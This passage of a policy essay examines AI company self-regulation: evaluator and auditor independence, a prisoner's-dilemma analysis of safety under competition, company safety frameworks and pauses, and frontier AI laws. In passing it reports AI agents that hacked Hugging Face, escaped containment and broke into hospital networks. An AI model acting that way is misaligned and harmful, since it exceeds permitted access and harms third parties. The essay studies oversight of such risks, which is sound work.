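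For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts grades AI companies on safety, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, and the highest grade was a C+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute campaigns for AI regulation. Its criteria include things it thinks companies should do but that they never promised, so a low grade may be fair criticism without being evidence of a broken promise.

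All these scores depend mainly on what companies choose to reveal. Only people with inside access can check whether a company keeps a promise about its internal work, such as monitoring every training run.

### Promises to let outsiders in

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as its employees, and on September 12 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes these voluntary agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but he argues that the agreements give evaluators less access than employees have.

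OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz suspects that the company is backing away from that stronger promise, though he hopes the agreements are only a first phase. If he is right about the access, OpenAI has met the accord but not yet Altman's pledge. The accord is much easier to satisfy because it calls for an independent evaluator without specifying what the evaluator may see.

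Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its independent evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work itself, though it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Earlier that month, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). This may not have broken any promise, but a company that chooses its own evaluators can exclude any it doesn't want.

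Evaluators can see more than the public does and still have limited access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that when METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic gave it five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This evidence is useful, but it is largely Anthropic's own account of itself. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the internal messages in which staff raised doubts.

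### Auditors whom the company chooses

The case for outside audits is strong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether developers' safety claims are accurate, and that in several respects AI gets less outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. The problem with the White House accord is that each company picks its own auditor.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could audit controls it had helped design, or agree to examine so little that a favorable report means almost nothing. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she stands to gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the gaps she describes are real.

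A company that chooses its own auditor can distort the result even when every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors examine the same safeguard and put its chance of failing at 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 12%, an average of 5%. A company that knows which auditor tends to be optimistic can hire that one, then truthfully announce that an independent auditor found a 1% risk.

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which proposes that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also proposes that companies bring in several organizations at once and let them say publicly where they disagree. In the example above, this would make both the 12% and the 1% public. Accenture appears to fail the condition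 on other business, because it has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the forum's twelve evaluation organizations are closely tied to the AI industry through their funding and staff. The chief executive of one member, for instance, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he finds that the forum's detailed conflict-of-interest rules cover an evaluator's current employment but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. The rules also cannot stop an evaluator from worrying that it won't be invited back if it writes a harsh report.

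*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been criticized for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much AI safety research. Those ties could bias an evaluator in either direction. Someone who joined the field out of fear that AI will cause a catastrophe may be more likely to exaggerate a danger than to hide it. The need to keep future access is a more serious concern, because it pushes every evaluator toward leniency, whatever they believe.

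There is some evidence that evaluators will report bad news. METR published an account of the Hugging Face attack that was embarrassing for OpenAI, although its assignment did not cover the company's own response. This suggests that a narrow assignment is a bigger problem than a dishonest report, and readers can easily overlook it.

Even an auditor with no conflicts of interest would have few standards to audit against. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that few organizations can assess frontier models rigorously and that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they examine, but they apply accounting rules that those companies did not write, and AI auditors do not yet have equivalent rules.

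In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad raises the same issue about Anthropic, asking whether the way it allows independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. She concludes that a meaningful, viable, effective and transparent evaluation system will take more work. Anthropic's remark about funding suggests that it partly agrees.

### Is the accord worth having?

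Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he calls it a path toward a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, and that companies also need that freedom to invent better safety measures.

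Londoño does not support voluntary schemes in general. In August he had criticized a separate White House plan for testing new models, which was voluntary and reportedly secret. In a post quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), he asked how people would know that models were safe if nobody published the results, and whether a company would still be liable for damage after making a false safety claim that the government had approved. The first question also applies to the accord, because its auditors report to the board and not to the public.

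Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia is more doubtful about putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expects the consequences of such failures to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm.

The two sides disagree partly because they compare the accord with different things. It is better than no accord, because it gives six companies specific things to do, some by specific dates, and the public can easily ask whether they have done them. Pascal compares it with binding law, and the 2023 commitments give him some support, since companies could show that they had met only about half of what those commitments required. The accord would do harm if legislators treated it as a reason not to act,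 but its signatories themselves wrote that law might follow.

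## Whether the duty holds when competitors ignore it

One objection to the duty is that a company that holds back alone doesn't protect anyone. Suppose a developer delays a model for three months to improve its safeguards, and a careless rival releases a similar model in the meantime. Customers switch to the rival, which spends their money on training its next model. The public faces much the same danger as if the careful developer had never waited, and that developer now has less influence over the industry.

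### Two companies

Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both use safeguards. A company that skips them can sell a cheaper product sooner, which takes 4 from its rival. But each company that skips them also causes expected harm (the size of the possible harm times its probability) of 3 to itself, 3 to its rival and 30 to outsiders.

If only company A skips safety work, it gains 4 by taking customers from company B, and its carelessness reduces each company's payoff by 3. A gets 10 + 4 − 3 = 11, and B gets 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. If both skip it, neither gains customers on balance, and each is harmed by its own carelessness and its rival's, so each gets 10 − 3 − 3 = 4.

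| | B uses safeguards | B skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses safeguards** | A gets 10, B gets 10, outsiders lose 0 | A gets 3, B gets 11, outsiders lose 30 |
| **A skips them** | A gets 11, B gets 3, outsiders lose 30 | A gets 4, B gets 4, outsiders lose 60 |

A earns 1 more by skipping, whatever B does. If B doesn't skip, A earns 11 instead of 10, and if B does, A earns 4 instead of 3. The same is true of B. If both companies care only about their own earnings, both skip and each earns 4, though each would have earned 10 if neither had skipped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

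If skipping carries an expected charge above 1, A does better by being careful. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 20 is an expected charge of 2. If B is careful, A would then earn 9 by skipping and 10 by being careful. If B is careless, A would earn 2 by skipping and 3 by being careful. Customers or engineers who avoid careless companies could have the same effect as a fine.

When B skips safety work, A's earnings fall from 10 to 3, and A can recover only 1 of the lost 7 by skipping it too. Nobody knows the real numbers. A company that fell far enough behind might lose its investors, and then staying careful would cost it much more than 1.

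### When one careless company is enough

So far this explains why a company might skip safeguards, but it doesn't justify doing so. If B skips them, outsiders lose 30, and if A responds by skipping them too, outsiders lose 60. A has gained 1 by causing other people to lose another 30, and B's bad behavior doesn't make that acceptable. Many AI harms add up this way. Two companies with badly contained agents will probably cause about twice as many break-ins as one.

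A might say that it needs to stay competitive to make the whole industry safer. But if staying competitive means skipping safeguards, A would have to prevent at least 30 units of harm elsewhere to offset the harm it does to outsiders, and 30 units is all the harm B does to them.

The objection is stronger if the danger is a single catastrophe that one careless company can cause and a second would make no worse. Outsiders then lose 30 whether one company skips or both do. Each company also suffers the 3 only once, so if both skip, each gets 7. A careful company facing a careless rival still gets 3, so its restraint now leaves it 4 worse off and protects nobody.

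A rival's carelessness makes a company's own safeguards nearly pointless only if that carelessness makes a catastrophe nearly certain. If two careless companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing one, the total risk is 19%, so the second company adds nine percentage points. If the rival alone creates a 90% risk, a second company with a 10% chance raises the total to only 91%. People who think a catastrophe is that likely have good reason to try to stop the rival, but less reason to believe that their own safeguards will save anyone.

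Two competing developers could each offer the excuse, truthfully, that its own restraint would make no difference, even though outsiders would be safe if both held back. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that makes no difference alone can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

### Fair shares

Suppose a flood relief fund needs $1 million from 1,000 people, and half of them refuse to pay. Does each of the others now owe $2,000, still owe $1,000, or owe less?

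The philosopher Liam Murphy defends the middle answer in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He thinks of helping others as a shared project in which nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. Peter Singer disagrees in *The Life You Can Save* (2009). He imagines several adults at a pond where an equal number of children are drowning. Each adult could save one child, but some walk away. Singer thinks someone who has already saved one child should go back for another.

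Thomas Hobbes offers an argument that the share can shrink. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people must always want to follow moral rules, but need not act on them without some assurance that others will do so too, because a person who behaves well when others don't becomes their prey.

Each developer has a full duty not to endanger people with its own models, whatever its competitors do, just as each person has a duty to drive sober even if a neighbor drives drunk. Murphy intended his limit for duties to help, so it would not excuse a developer that skipped its own safeguards. Hobbes's argument might permit a company to protect itself against a ruthless competitor, but it does not excuse carelessly endangering those who never threatened the company, such as a hospital that loses its network to the company's agents.

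Other tasks are shared, such as research that makes every company's models safer or tools that help hospitals resist attacks. If half the industry does none of this work, Murphy would ask the rest only for their usual share, while Singer would ask for more. Singer seems closer to the truth. The careful companies can fairly complain about the others, but the people in danger did not cause the shortfall. Developers also helped create the danger, unlike the adults at the pond, which makes it harder for them to justify stopping at their usual share.

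A developer has the same duty to make its own systems safe even if a rival is careless, and it may owe more to the common effort on safety. A possible exception is a catastrophe that the rival is almost certain to cause anyway.

### What the safety frameworks allow

Developers have written the competition objection into their own safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach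 to the most serious risks.

The third condition matters most. If harms add up, weakening a safeguard nearly always increases the overall risk, so OpenAI could rarely use the clause honestly. It might be able to if a rival had already given everyone the same dangerous ability, because refusing to answer a question protects few people when a free model will answer it. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met, and it would have a commercial reason to decide that it was.

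Google DeepMind took a broader position in February 2025, when it wrote in its framework that adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some protections do society much less good unless everyone uses them. This is true of protections against a catastrophe that any one company could cause, but much less true of protections against ordinary break-ins. The latest version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update. The analysis criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

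Anthropic originally promised more than either. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not adopt adequate protections before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy on February 24, 2026. Semafor describes the change as a move from a fixed trigger for stopping to more flexible responses.

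Anthropic's reason was essentially the competition objection. In a passage of the new policy quoted by PC Gamer, it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

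The argument that pausing lets less careful rivals take the lead is serious, but it applies to some dangers more than others. If Anthropic stopped developing a model because it might escape, rivals could overtake it. The pause would still protect people from that model, though. The argument also depends on Anthropic's position in the race. A company in the lead can slow down for a while before anyone overtakes it, so it has a weaker excuse than a company in third place.

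Anthropic had also made a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers how far the company broke its word by abandoning its earlier commitments. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the old strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. A company may learn that a promise was unwise, but Anthropic could easily have foreseen competition in 2023. If it meant to pause only when its rivals did, it should have said so from the start, so that nobody relied on an unconditional promise.

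The policy's history also gives some evidence that one company's restraint can affect others. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework. Others followed, and their frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The practice that spread was setting conditions for dangerous models, which is much easier than stopping work on one. Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* version 3.4, has a separate appendix for its commitments related to competitors.

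### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the late summer of 2026. In August, it paused frontier training and moved resources toward safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Axios described this as a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited as reasons the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

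The second pause, after the escape of September 20, lasted until October 1 and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and OpenAI's public services for developers kept running. OpenAI decided not to restart the training run that had led to the escape, and planned a new one with more measures to keep agents on task.

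OpenAI also delayed a product on September 28: GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its released Astra model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Altman said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

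So a leading developer can stop without first getting its rivals to agree. But the pauses did limited harm to OpenAI's business, since they lasted only weeks and it kept selling its existing models. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, because another serious escape after the Hugging Face attack could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. In the two-company example, these risks would lower the expected payoff from skipping safeguards, and they may well have made caution the better choice for OpenAI.

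According to 北京商报, Anthropic responded to escapes in its own tests by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, freezing part of its reinforcement learning setup, and pausing nonessential training. OpenAI therefore did not face the situation the objection describes, where one company stops and all its competitors carry on.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, argues for shared limits on AI that apply to every developer. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on an AI news site, reports that OpenAI describes its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argues that a lab holding back alone can fall behind. This is good evidence of what worries OpenAI but weaker evidence of how far a pause sets a lab back, because a company asking for limits on its rivals has a reason to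 emphasize the disadvantage of acting alone.

### Calls to slow down together

On September 12, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, which might outpace people's ability to control it. Second, agents with the same faults as those that attacked Hugging Face, but greater abilities, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

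Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had, but he did not propose a halt. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023, when others first called for a pause, he thought it made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

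His plan has three steps:

1. Each company lets independent evaluators work inside it, as Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged that month.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic pledged to go ahead with inspection, a relatively small burden, whatever its rivals did. But it wanted other companies to join it before it accepted a general limit on speed. That second step needs the other companies' participation and also help from governments, because some forms of coordination raise legal problems.

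The response was unusually friendly. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers. He also doubts that companies will restrain themselves with so much money at stake, especially if they are unsure competitors will do the same.

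Some critics suspected Amodei's motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that he was arguing for concentrating economic and technological power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit on AI development that applied equally to all developers would probably help the leader keep its lead. But outsiders would be safer under a good limit even if Anthropic also profited from it. Suspicion of Amodei's motives is therefore a better reason to keep Anthropic from designing the limit than to reject having one.

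Amodei's longer-term answer to the competition objection is what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice works and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If careful companies reliably gained enough staff and customers this way, skipping safeguards would no longer be an advantage.

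The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own experience, and he admits that although leading gives a company more influence over the others, it also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He thinks this is a bad bargain because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example.

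Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it does not. Amodei also writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is close to the unconditional promise Anthropic dropped in February, but much vaguer about what would make the company stop.

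None of this reliably shows how much a developer would lose by acting alone. OpenAI's pauses suggest that a rich company can withstand stopping for a few weeks. Nobody has tested whether it could withstand stopping for a year while its competitors continued, which is when the objection would be most persuasive. The loss also depends on the safeguard. Switching on the monitor that was missing in July is very unlikely to have made OpenAI lose the race.

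A company that really cannot adopt a safeguard alone and stay competitive can still push for rules that would make its rivals adopt it too, since supporting such rules puts it at little disadvantage. Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, called in September for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. OpenAI's November proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new threshold of ability, but it leaves open where the first threshold lies and what evidence would be enough to pass it. Until those details are settled, no company can tell what its rivals would have to do.

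## Whether obeying the law is enough, and whether self-policing can replace it

Rules that bind every developer would weaken the excuse that a careful company only loses ground to a careless one. California and the European Union already have such rules, and New York and Illinois will join them on January 1, 2027. A developer might conclude that obeying these laws is enough. Supporters of self-policing think companies could keep their systems safe without such laws.

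### A minimum or the whole duty

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents has got into a hospital's network, and the law requires it to report the incident within 15 days. If the law covers everything the developer owes, the developer may wait until the fifteenth day, but if the law is only a minimum, it should phone the hospital the same day.

There is a serious case that developers who obey the law have met their responsibility for safety. Legislators answer to voters and can weigh a danger to patients against benefits that a safety team might never consider. A written rule tells companies in advance what they must do and imposes the same costs on their rivals. Friedman's complaint was that a manager who adds stricter limits is deciding how much risk the public should bear.

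This argument works only if legislators knew about a risk and decided to allow it. When they set a speed limit, they know roughly how many people will die at that speed, but they cannot know what a developer's testers found last week in a model nobody else has seen. A gap in an AI law is therefore more likely to be something legislators missed than something they approved.

Companies also help create the gaps in the law. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53, California's frontier AI law, after the technology industry lobbied them. The industry was divided, with an Assembly committee analysis listing Anthropic among the bill's supporters and two technology groups among its opponents. But a company that lobbied for a gap can hardly cite it as proof that the public accepts the risk.

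OpenAI had opposed SB 53. A month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", in a statement quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). Whatever its motives, OpenAI can't easily make that request and also claim that SB 53 already covered all its responsibilities.

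### What the laws require now

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) explains. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a danger of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and periodically send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They may not silence employees who report serious dangers. ZwillGen, a law firm, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

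| Law | Models it covers | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 training operations | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same | Largely the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents | In force from January 1, 2027 |
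| Illinois, SB 315 | Largely the same | Largely the same, plus a yearly independent audit | In force from January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Document the model and respect copyright; for systemic risk, also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

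The three state laws are so similar that they amount to a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center likewise expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that most of the Illinois law's duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

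The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance some other way.

The penalties differ much more than the duties. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum is $600 million, while New York's maximum for a first violation is less than half an hour's revenue.

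### Companies write the rules they must follow

In California, developers choose which safeguards to build. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalize it for breaking that framework, according to a bill analysis published by the California Legislature. A signatory of the European code likewise writes its own safety framework and sends it to the EU's AI Office. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging around this approach.

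In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite describe a version of enforced self-regulation in which each company writes rules to suit its own business, and a regulator approves them or sends them back if they are too lax. The company's compliance staff do most of the inspecting, and the regulator checks that they do it properly. A company that breaks its approved rules breaks the law. The aim is to use the company's knowledge of its own business without relying on its good will.

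SB 53 doesn't require an official to agree that a framework is strict enough before the company adopts it, and the company may later weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by making vague promises than by making strict, specific ones. Suppose one developer promises to monitor every test in which a model has hacking tools, and another promises to monitor its tests "as appropriate". If both leave the monitor off during such a test, the first has plainly broken its framework and may have to pay $1 million, while the second can argue that monitoring was not appropriate.

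Illinois is the first state to pass a law requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). But the auditor's job is to check compliance, and a vague framework is easier to comply with.

Legislators have good reasons to start this way. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, so mandatory transparency is the right first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a group of policy researchers, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Because companies have much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards, and it gives public bodies some power to verify their claims.

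This defense of SB 53 is also an argument against treating compliance as enough. If California passed the law partly to find out which safeguards work, obeying it can't show that a developer has the right ones.

### Capable models below the threshold

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations assumes that more computation makes a model more capable and so more dangerous. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on how the company's models have improved, which give a reason to doubt that the threshold works (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

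Anthropic's figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply to the post points out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models are above the threshold. If one is, the company still counts as a frontier developer. But SB 53 requires a framework only for a developer's frontier models, so the developer does not need one for a highly capable model just below the threshold.

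IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, since companies rarely ask for rules that would burden them more than their rivals.

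A lower computation threshold might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally define a critical safety incident by actual harm, such as death or injury, with an exception for some models that deceive their developers. A break-in that exposes private data but injures nobody could fall outside that definition however much computation the model used. California nevertheless sued OpenAI over the attack in November, so its officials evidently thought OpenAI had obligations beyond SB 53's reporting rule.

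David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would impose costs on smaller developers and so help richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. His objection is much weaker if the rule applies only to companies with large revenues, as Anthropic proposes, but that would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

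The lower threshold would also go out of date. Suppose that each year developers learn to train an equally capable model with a third of the computation. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and would fall below the new threshold soon after that. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned of this problem before SB 53 became law. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year afterward, but the agency can only recommend changes.

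McCandlish suggests that regulators also look at what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. This would be better than counting training operations alone, though it requires tests that regulators trust. Meanwhile, a developer that knows its model can hack into hospitals has the same reason to contain it whether training it took 9 × 10^25 operations or 11 × 10^25.

### Obeying the law as a defense in court

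A developer facing a lawsuit might raise the regulatory compliance defense, arguing that it followed every regulation. American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. If a railroad puts up the legally required warning sign at a crossing where a hill hides the trains, a jury may still find that it should have installed a bell.

The defense is stronger when a regulator has examined the product itself. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law suits over medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration has fully reviewed and approved. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed suits over a device that the agency had cleared only because it was similar to one already on sale. SB 53 gives developers a much weaker basis for the defense than either kind of review, because it doesn't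 require any official to examine the model.

Some bills would give developers more protection from liability. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defense against claims for injury or property damage. Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, proposed to shield a frontier developer from liability for disasters such as those killing 100 or more people, if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Neither bill is among the three state frontier laws. Illinois's governor signed a different bill, SB 315, in July 2026.

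Supporters of such shields have a point that after a disaster, a jury can easily see which precaution would have prevented it, while the developer had to choose among hundreds beforehand. Protection from lawsuits might also persuade companies to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

Shielding developers from liability can make prevention a waste of money for them. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and the developer could find and fix it for $2 million. If the developer would have to pay for the harm, its expected cost is $10 million, so it should look for the flaw. If publishing a report removes its liability, it saves $2 million by not looking. An exception for recklessness helps only partly, because recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, so a developer that never looked could keep its protection.

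A liability shield is easier to justify if a developer can earn it only through a demanding outside review and loses it by hiding a danger. Publishing a report is not enough to earn it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a policy blueprint for regulating AI, argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations. It adds that the hardest part is turning this principle into a workable standard.

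### The case for self-policing and the case against

Supporters of self-policing can point to the weaknesses of these laws. California set a threshold in 2025, and a year later most of Anthropic's new models fell below it. Companies can also replace a bad rule quickly. OpenAI tightened its isolation and monitoring within weeks of the July attack, while Congress has yet to pass any of the frontier AI bills before it. Expertise is also scarce outside the companies. One of the writers of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

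The people who know most about a danger also work for the company that would lose money by admitting it. An outside reviewer helps only if the company lets it publish what it finds. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. That concern is reasonable, and METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions had happened, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. A public inspector could see the same confidential information, keep it secret, and still order the company to make changes.

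Self-policing also doesn't penalize companies that break their commitments or bind companies that made none. The December deadlines for the White House accord are still voluntary, as Stan points out, and no Chinese developer signed the accord.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, focuses on the conflict of interest. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) stresses the need to ensure that AI labs' decisions serve the public interest. A company may sincerely want to protect the public and still overestimate how well its plans do so.

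Companies' efforts to influence legislation partly support this concern. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim favors strong regulation and attributes the draft to Anthropic's business interests, which is only one possible explanation. But the company had also proposed a stricter computing threshold that would burden it more than others. It seems to want tough rules on some points and lighter ones on others, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to Anthropic.

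### Nuclear power, stockbrokers and Boeing

Other dangerous or easily abused industries have policed themselves for decades, with varying success.

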